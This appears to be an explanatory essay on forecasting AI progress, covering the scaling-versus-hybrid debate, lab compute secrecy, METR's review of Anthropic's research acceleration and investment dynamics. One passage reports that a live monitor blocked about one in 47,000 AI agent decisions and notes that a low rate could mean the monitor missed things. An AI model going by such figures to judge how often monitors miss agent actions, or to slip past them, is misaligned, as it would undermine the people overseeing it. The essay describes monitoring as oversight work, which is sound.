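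Supporters of deep learning who were right about the approach could still be wrong about its effects. Geoffrey Hinton, AlexNet's third author, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously read scans better than they did within five years. Six years later, as Marcus points out, it had not replaced any radiologists.

### The case for scaling

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was 117 times larger than an earlier model of nearly the same design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, but it could learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's loss was still falling along the predicted curve, although Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out at around 100 billion.

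Gwern argues that to predict every text as well as a person can, a model would have to understand what the person understands. A model easily learns which letters are common and which strings of letters are words, and then it learns grammar. The remaining errors are rare and hard to remove. For example, a model that predicts that ice cream will melt in a freezer will occasionally get a word wrong, and it can only correct this by learning something about freezers.

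Gwern had known this argument for years without finding it convincing. Learning to reason this way might have taken more text than exists, or impossibly large models. GPT-3 was evidence that a feasible amount of text and a feasible model size might be enough. The "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, more sophisticated behavior will emerge as they train larger versions. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers would need to invent many separate parts and could then scale up each one.

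According to the formula in Gwern's essay, a thousand times more compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do, and added that apparently nobody else knew either. Gwern also asks critics to name a specific task and number that would change their minds, but the essay's own claims about intelligence don't meet that standard.

Gwern's less formal guesses had mixed results. Gwern wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race between companies. Gwern also asked whether people would soon be discussing a far larger network, trained on text, images and video, at the center of a reinforcement-learning system that practised thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer given in a note added in 2025 was "Roughly, yes".

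In a follow-up from May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern made predictions for the next two years and later graded many of them. The worst miss was the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, since ChatGPT came out six months later. Gwern also guessed that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, because language models were getting better at coding and at working through problems in steps. That guess now looks very good, but Gwern introduced it with "Perhaps math?", so it is hard to know how much credit to give Gwern for it.

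### The doubts of the GPT-3 years

A forum post from this period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but would remain weak at it compared with their other skills, and "little will come of it". The post allowed that the models might one day become parts of a more general system.

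In a March 2022 essay in Nautilus, Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding, and that they are observed trends that could stop. He cited research in which larger models had improved little at reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. When he gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, the model had the person drink the mixture and die. A program with hand-written rules had also beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack.

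From this he concluded that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that the best way forward was a hybrid of networks and symbols, which are explicit codes that a program handles by exact rules. He counted two DeepMind successes, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, as hybrids. AlphaGo combined a network with a step-by-step search through possible moves.

The first conclusion looked wrong a year later, when GPT-4 did much better than earlier models on MMLU and Hindsight Neglect. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay did argue that, but it also suggested that the limit might be close, and readers could check only that suggestion within a year or two. In a review two years later, *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that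 he would raise the same concerns again.

Minsky and Papert, Marcus, and SemiAnalysis in its 2026 forecast about Google each described a real weakness accurately but wrongly expected it to last. A list of a system's failures helps people decide whether to rely on it today, but gives little idea of how hard those failures will be to fix.

### The critics of 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers and a survey of the field. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

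The survey had 475 respondents. Van der Weij notes that 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* records that only 36% answered the questions on that topic. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 170 people. The larger problem is that the result can't be scored, because the question as reported sets no date, experts disagree about what counts as AGI, and "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%.

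Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, supported deep learning but doubted that language models were the right way to use it. In January 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told an audience at Davos that the current kind of language model had perhaps three to five years left. After that, he expected nobody sensible to use one as the central part of an AI system. Few other critics have given their forecasts a deadline. He favored models that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video.

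Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, made a different criticism in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent system should try things and learn from what happens. He added that the model has no goal in the world and doesn't change when something surprises it. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models because such systems won't run out of data. Patel asked why labs couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that they could in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to move beyond it.

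Patel also raised language models' gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a mathematician works out the consequences of known rules, while the physical world's rules have to be learned. He made the point again in 2026, saying "We can do the math things" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He added that the field lacks any system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. As stated, that claim is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero did both in board games. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, narrowed it to systems that discover their own abstract concepts.

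Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded the neolab Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that an "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything. His main concern is that models generalize far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to one who practised for 100 hours, did nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. After some readers took him to mean that progress would stop, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

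### What 2026 settled

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

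| Claim | Date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Little will come of larger models' abstract reasoning | GPT-3 years | Wrong for systems built on them, untested for text prediction alone |
| Deep learning may be near diminishing returns | March 2022 | Wrong |
| Hybrids with symbols are the best way forward | March 2022 | Depends on what counts as a hybrid |
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | March 2025 | Open, with no date or agreed test |
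| Language models will stop being the central part of AI systems | January 2025 | Open until 2028–2030 |
| Systems that learn from experience will overtake language models | September 2025 | Open, with no date |
| Scaling will keep helping but leave something important missing | November 2025 | First half right, second half too vague to score |

The proof refutes the view that a system with a language model at its core could never do original abstract reasoning. It is much weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because he had made an exception for mathematics 14 months earlier. He made that exception after the Olympiad results, so it may partly have been a response to them, but he has a reason for it, which is that Lean's rules are known in advance and a computer can check each attempt.

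Research is a better test of Sutton's view, because no set of rules gives the result of an experiment, but the evidence from research is mixed. Anthropic's 26% figure is the company's estimate of its own product, based on ratings by its own models. Hong reported that the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. This looks like the gap between test scores and real work that Sutskever described, but it doesn't show whether closing that gap requires a new approach or only more of the current one.

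The results of 2026 also can't show that language models were the best route, because no other approach has had comparable funding or chips designed around it. A system that learned from experience might have needed a tenth of the compute, or might go further in robotics. LeCun and Sutton could both be right that language models weren't the best route, even though the models did far more by 2026 than many critics expected.

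### Which side gets the credit

The approach that succeeded in 2026 differed from the one people had argued about in 2020, because later models added reinforcement learning, long reasoning, and tools such as search engines and programs. In a slide that Gwern reproduces, LeCun compared learning to a cake, with learning from raw data as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. By late 2025, Sutskever had heard that labs were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for learning from raw data.

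Supporters of scaling can call all this scaling, because the core is still a large network and each addition uses more compute. Supporters of hybrids (also called neurosymbolic AI) can point to Lean, a proof checker that handles symbols by exact rules, and say that combining it with a network is what Marcus recommended. He has said that systems with added reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", according to You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*. Sutton considers language models a good example of the Bitter Lesson because they made use of enormous computation, but also a warning because they depend on human knowledge. Sutskever admitted that if someone finds a whole new way to train models, it would be unclear whether to call that scaling.

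The choice of definition can matter more than the forecaster's skill. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 70% chance that a hybrid would be the first AI system to prove a famous conjecture. If a model that uses a proof checker counts as a hybrid, the forecast scores 0.09. If a hybrid must have symbolic reasoning built into the model itself, it scores 0.49.

Measuring each part's contribution doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result can depend on the order in which the parts are added. A hypothetical system might solve 80% of a set of problems using both a neural network and symbolic tools, 60% with the network alone, 5% with the tools alone, and none with neither. Adding the tools to the network gains 20 points, a quarter of the total, but starting with the tools gains only 5, a sixteenth. The Decoder reported that 60% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought human-like reasoning would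 need at least half symbolic methods, but "half symbolic" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a way to count.

### How to word the bet

A better bet would describe the possible systems in advance and leave out the names of the approaches. In March 2022, Gwern and Marcus could have divided 100% among these answers to the question of which system would first prove a conjecture from an agreed list by the end of 2026:

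1. A network trained only to predict human-made data, with no outside tools.
2. A network that starts with such training and adds trial and error, long reasoning or general-purpose tools.
3. A network with symbolic reasoning built into its design.
4. A system that learns mainly from its own experience, with little human-made data.
5. Any other AI system.
6. None by the deadline.

The second answer describes Claude best. To place the bet, Gwern would have had to decide whether "scaling" meant the first answer or the second, and Marcus whether "hybrid" meant the second or the third. If both had put most of their probability on the second, they would have learned that they agreed about mathematics and that their dispute was mainly over terminology.

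The categories should depend on features a judge can check. Labs usually keep secret how much compute they spend on each stage of training, but a judge can run a model with its tools switched off, and a lab can state whether a model's parameters change while people use it. The last feature would make a good test of Sutton's view, with a prediction such as "On December 31, 2030, the top model on a named index will keep adjusting its parameters in response to an individual user."

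Without the word "individual," both sides could claim to have won on the day they made the bet, because the coding tool Cursor already updates one of its models with data from many users at once. Javed counts this as continual learning, though an inefficient kind.

The claim that another approach would be more efficient needs a compute limit as well as a deadline. One version would be: "By the end of 2030, a system trained without human-made text, using at most a tenth of the compute of Claude Fable 5.2, will match its score on a named set of tests." An independent judge would need both systems' compute records. Without a deadline, no result could count against Javed, but a fair deadline has to be several years away because he expects a new approach to perform worse before it performs better.

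## What outside observers cannot see

AI companies keep private most of the records that could show which development strategy is better. Disclosure would give outsiders those records, but even complete access wouldn't reveal outcomes that haven't happened yet, such as how well a rival's next model will do.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable models since 1950. About half have no figure for training compute, including many of the newest leading models, according to Our World in Data, a research website. Developers had not directly reported the compute for any of the leading models in Ritchie's timeline (2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*), and almost every model there from the past year lacks even a rough estimate.

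The seven highest estimates of training compute all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November, may be missing from this group because it trains with less compute or because nobody can estimate how much it uses.

When a developer doesn't report its compute, Epoch AI often works from the hardware, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. In its simplest form, the calculation is

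training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Each chip's peak is about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so the lab uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. If an outsider knows only that the lab used 50,000 to 150,000 chips for 45 to 135 days, at 25% to 50% of peak speed, the highest possible estimate of that total is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 times the lowest.

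Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that real estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If effective compute grows fortyfold a year, as in the earlier example, a 30-fold error equals 11 months of progress, while the leading labs were often only weeks apart in 2026.

### How a lab divides its compute

Outsiders know more about a lab's total compute, but even a company's own figures can be ambiguous. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity in gigawatts without making clear whether it meant the computing equipment alone or whole buildings, including their cooling. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI meant the equipment alone, and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, that estimate would fall to just over 1 million. OpenAI's figures probably also leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers,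 which could raise the total by as much as 25%.

Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, though this split matters as much as the total. If two labs each have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one uses 40% for research and the other 70%, the second has 1.75 times as much research compute.

### Failed runs and unreleased models

Outsiders know about Llama 4 Behemoth because Meta announced it before finishing it, and about Gemini 3.5 Pro because Google had promised to release it. The leading labs don't publish lists of the training runs they abandon. A lab that succeeded with three of three large runs can therefore look the same as one that succeeded with three of nine, although the first probably has better methods.

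Labs also have unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares two estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that Anthropic had otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

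### What METR learned with more access

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, usually gets limited access. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how METR, where she works, gathered information for a report on several AI companies. METR had to justify each question by linking it to the risk of losing control of AI, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR had ten business days to test the model, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary.

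Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was not paid for the work. Its staff saw measurements from training runs, training compute figures, scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

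METR concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

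According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

The result still surprised many well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people at the labs had been saying publicly that progress was accelerating. On this question, outsiders would have done better to believe them. The assessment is less useful for predicting which lab will lead, because METR examined only one this closely and the others may have sped up too.

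### What Anthropic proposed to measure

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. In September 2026, the company proposed that frontier labs publish three measurements: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI did, and a separate instance of Claude rated the results on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic used these ratings to calculate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.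 An outsider could use the trend to judge whether a lab's research is likely to speed up. Comparing two labs would be harder if each used its own model as the judge.

The second measurement is mainly about safety. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A low rate could mean the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things, and either way it reveals little about whose models will be best.

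The compute measurement is the most useful one for judging a strategy. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But Anthropic's first figures covered only one week in July, and a single week may be unusual if a large training run has just started or ended. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

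### What stock-market filings reveal

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to file audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business. Investors can sue over false statements, so a claim in a filing generally deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in an early November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. The earlier wording would have been safe whatever happened next. Companies have good reason to warn investors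 about anything that might go wrong, so readers can learn little from a risk warning about how probable an event is.

Filings can also reveal something about other companies. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting its chips from cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Companies often name or mention a customer once it accounts for 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one had reached 10%.

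Financial accounts show what a company earns and spends, but they don't have to show how much compute it used to train a model or how many training runs it abandoned. They are least helpful for a lab inside a much larger company. Alphabet publishes detailed accounts, but Epoch AI still had to guess what share of Google's chips DeepMind uses.

### Whether insiders do better

Insiders have an advantage in narrow technical forecasts. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, using data no outsider had. But insiders have made some large mistakes in predicting how their models would compare with rivals' and how the public would react.

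When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The Atlantic later reported that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The staff knew how good the model was, but they couldn't predict from that how popular a free and simple chat window would be.

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. After ChatGPT came out, Google executives told employees that wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a startup's. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's executives seem to have judged the danger to the company's reputation fairly well, but underestimated how readily people would adopt a chatbot that made mistakes.

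In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Llama and other open models could well become the most advanced and widely used that year. Llama 4 disappointed three months later. Zuckerberg could see Meta's internal test results but not its competitors', and he had a strong reason to sound confident to investors.

These cases don't show that insiders are usually wrong, because people remember surprising mistakes and rarely write about internal forecasts that came true. Nobody has published a large set of dated forecasts by lab employees to compare with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions.

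Insiders can also misjudge their own work. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI had sped up employees' work by a factor of about 1.55, and expects that well-informed employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

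A company's stake in the answer can affect what it publishes even when its internal estimate is careful. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between "less than two" and "about two" mattered because Anthropic's threshold was two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

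### What full access would leave unknown

A simple model helps to separate secrecy from real uncertainty. Suppose two labs look equally strong from outside, and an observer has to say which one's next model will score higher. Half of the variation in each score comes from things that people inside the lab already know, such as early test results. The other half comes from things that nobody knows yet. If the scores follow bell curves and are independent, then

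chance of picking the right lab = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

where s is the share of the variation in the gap between the two scores that the observer can see.

| Observer | s | Chance of picking the right lab |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outsider | 0 | 50% |
| Employee of one lab | 0.25 | 67% |
| Someone with full access to both labs | 0.5 | 75% |

In this example, secrecy accounts for 25 percentage points of the outsider's shortfall, and the other 25 would remain even with full access. An employee of one lab gets two-thirds of the possible benefit of access without any private information about the rival.

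The figure of one half for how much insiders know of what matters is invented, and the share should fall as the forecast reaches further ahead. Insiders may know almost everything that matters about their own model a month before its release, but a year before, they may not have chosen the training method. If they know only a tenth, full access to both labs raises the chance of a correct forecast from 50% to 60%. Secrecy is therefore probably a large part of the problem for forecasts a few weeks ahead and a much smaller part for forecasts a year ahead.

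### Which disclosures would help most

The most valuable disclosure for ranking the labs would probably be each lab's total compute and how it is split between research and customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report this regularly and that outside auditors check it. The auditors would have to confirm that a company uses its known compute as it claims and has no other compute. Lifland wants these reports mainly as a step towards slowing AI development, but forecasters could use them too.

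In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the line between work that makes models more capable and other work is too fuzzy to classify perfectly, and they would rather count too much as capability work than too little. For comparing labs, having them all follow the same rule matters more than getting the rule exactly right.

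Knowing the training compute for each released model would also help observers. This information would come too late to predict that model's score, but it would show how efficiently the lab had used its compute. After several models, an observer could see whether one lab's methods were consistently better and combine that with the lab's planned compute to forecast its next model. Labs would need to count compute the same way, because an operation on low-precision numbers does less work than one on high-precision numbers, and Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for the difference.

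Old internal forecasts would be the best test of whether insiders can predict their own success. Anthropic already forecasts its future models' results. An outside evaluator could hold such forecasts from several labs, then score and publish them after the models come out.

The labs' main argument for secrecy is that disclosure would help their competitors. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra would like full research transparency but accepts that it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China. The argument is strong for training methods, since other labs copied OpenAI's reasoning method within months.

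Competition is a weaker argument for keeping compute figures secret. Ritchie points out that companies already know these numbers because they need them for reports to regulators, and that they could publish them immediately. Still, a lab that saw a rival match its score with a third of the compute would know that a better method existed and might look harder for it. Publishing the figures six months late would make them less useful to rivals while still letting outsiders compare the labs' efficiency.

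## Whether investment reveals the winner or helps create it

Investors have to choose which labs to fund without waiting for the labs to disclose more. When they buy part of a lab, they judge its strategy on a known date and stand to lose money if they are wrong. If investors are good at this, an outsider could follow their choices. But their money also pays for chips and researchers, so a lab may succeed partly because investors chose it.

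### What a valuation predicts

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share on November 18, 2026. That valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Very roughly,

valuation = chance of success × value if the company succeeds

A company's valuation doesn't imply a probability of success, as the price of a prediction-market contract does, because the payout isn't fixed. An investor might buy shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation because they see a 30% chance that the company will be worth $5 trillion, or a 75% chance that it will be worth $2 trillion. Valuations of companies with several businesses are even harder to interpret. SpaceX was valued at $1.77 trillion at its own IPO in June, more than Anthropic, but that price included its rocket business, and its AI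 models ranked last among those of the five big American labs in November.

Share prices also change for reasons unrelated to the models. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had dropped to around $95 by mid-afternoon. Pejic writes that they later rose from about $82 to over $110 within a week, partly because a major stock index had added the company. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, regardless of their managers' opinion of Claude.

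Private investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. If the November price was right, the February price was either far too low or reflected a large chance of failure.

### Whether professional investors can pick

In 1999 two venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, each put $12.5 million into Google. One of them, Sequoia Capital, had made 320 times its money by 2005. A third firm, Bessemer, had turned Google down. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) tell this story in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* and then ask how often such investors can tell a future Google from other young companies.

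They first looked at all American startups that received early-stage venture money for the first time between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended in a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of the total gross return.

One large and successful venture firm also gave Kerr and colleagues the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and later returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in returns. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed.

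The partners may still have had some skill, because the data cover only companies they had already decided to fund. Suppose that across all startups the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later returns, that both follow bell curves, and that the firm funds the top 1% by score. Among the funded companies, the correlation falls to about 0.1 because their scores are so similar. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) cites a survey in which venture investors report funding roughly 1% of the companies they consider. The same effect could help explain why compute predicts the ranking of the leading labs so poorly, since a lab needs a lot of compute to be one of them.

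Jang and Kaplan avoided the problem by using records from a Chicago firm that kept data on the companies it turned down. The firm considered over 8,000 startups between 2015 and 2021, studied 366 in depth and funded 114. About 10% of all the startups later raised at least $10 million in venture capital, compared with 15% of those the firm studied in depth but rejected and 32% of those it funded.

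The firm could evidently choose better than chance, though about two-thirds of its choices never raised $10 million. Raising money depends on other investors' opinions, so it doesn't prove that a product is good. In this case, though, it was associated with better returns. Half of the firm's investments that had raised at least that much were worth over three times what the firm had paid, compared with about 10% of the others.

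The firm also scored each startup's team, product and market. A good team score predicted that a startup would raise its first $1 million, but not that it would raise more than $10 million or survive. The product and market scores predicted those outcomes better. The results are noisy, and they come from small software, health and finance companies in the Midwest. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about paying billions of dollars for a famous team with no product yet.

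When a rating comes with money, the money can also help make the rating come true. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) avoids this problem by studying a free mentoring service at MIT. The service's staff write a short summary of each business idea in a standard form. About 100 experienced founders and executives read each summary and decide whether they would like to help, without meeting the entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs never learn how many people volunteered, and they normally start with two to four mentors even if more volunteer.

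Of the 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, 22.4% went on to sell a product or service and earn regular revenue. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software.

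An AI lab doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it sells software but spends most of its money on research and machines. Scott and colleagues also found that much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. They suggest that combining many different opinions mattered more than specialist knowledge.

### When early luck lasts

Some venture firms do well for decades, which looks like skill. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) tested this on investments that American firms made between 1961 and 2008, about 20% of which led to an IPO. For each extra IPO among a firm's first ten investments, the IPO rate of its later investments was 1.6 percentage points higher, or about 8% in relative terms. Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only investments made in the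 same year, state, industry and stage.

To separate luck from skill, the study measured a firm's early success by how well other firms did when they invested in the same kinds of company, in the same places and years. A firm that happened to start in a booming industry would do well on this measure even if it had chosen its companies at random. Early success of this kind predicted later success just as strongly, so skill at picking companies seems to explain little of the lasting advantage. Firms with early success were also no better than others at choosing new industries or regions.

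Early success gave investment firms access to better deals. They joined larger groups of investors and bought into companies at later stages, when it was easier to see which would do well. Founders and other investors took the early success as a sign of quality and wanted to work with these firms, which helped keep them successful. The advantage faded, but could last a decade or more.

An AI lab that leads because of good timing could benefit in the same way. Researchers would want to join it, cloud companies would offer it chips, and investors would accept a smaller stake for the same money. Its later success would look like proof that its strategy had been best.

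### How money turns into better models

In what Epoch AI calls the "compute feedback loop," better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. A high valuation speeds up the loop by letting a lab spend money it hasn't earned yet. Anthropic's financing in 2026 shows each step.

First, a higher valuation lets a lab raise more money for the same share of the company. In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion by selling about 8% of itself. In May it sold about 7% for $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it raised $107 billion, again for about 7%. The $107 billion includes $26 billion from seven partners, among them Google and Nvidia.

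The lab then commits the money to compute. Anthropic's IPO filing lists $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, about $441 billion of which it can't cancel (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Other accounts of the filing give totals from $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to about $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The deals include up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

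The next step, turning compute into better models, is the least certain, as Meta found with Llama 4. If the models do improve, customers pay for them. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and the number of businesses paying it over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. Investors then value the lab more highly, and it can repeat the cycle with more money.

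But customers seem to have paid for most of Anthropic's compute in 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Investors' money mattered more earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars. The unspent cash probably still helps, because a cloud company is more willing to sign a long contract with a customer that can clearly pay.

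Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google sells it chips and computing capacity, so part of what Google invests comes back as orders. Google could therefore have reason to invest even if it doubted that Anthropic would win. Its investment is weaker evidence about Anthropic's strategy than the same sum from an investor who does no other business with the company.

### Whether the loop keeps the leader in front

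The loop produces a permanent winner only if an advantage grows each time around. Suppose that one lab has R times as much effective compute as its rival, and that after one turn of the loop it has

R^k

times as much. If k is 0.5, a twofold advantage shrinks to 1.4 and then 1.2. If k is 1.2, it grows to 2.3 and then 2.7. Copying and distillation lower k, as do investors who put money into the lab that is behind. Research automation could raise it. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning the use of AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

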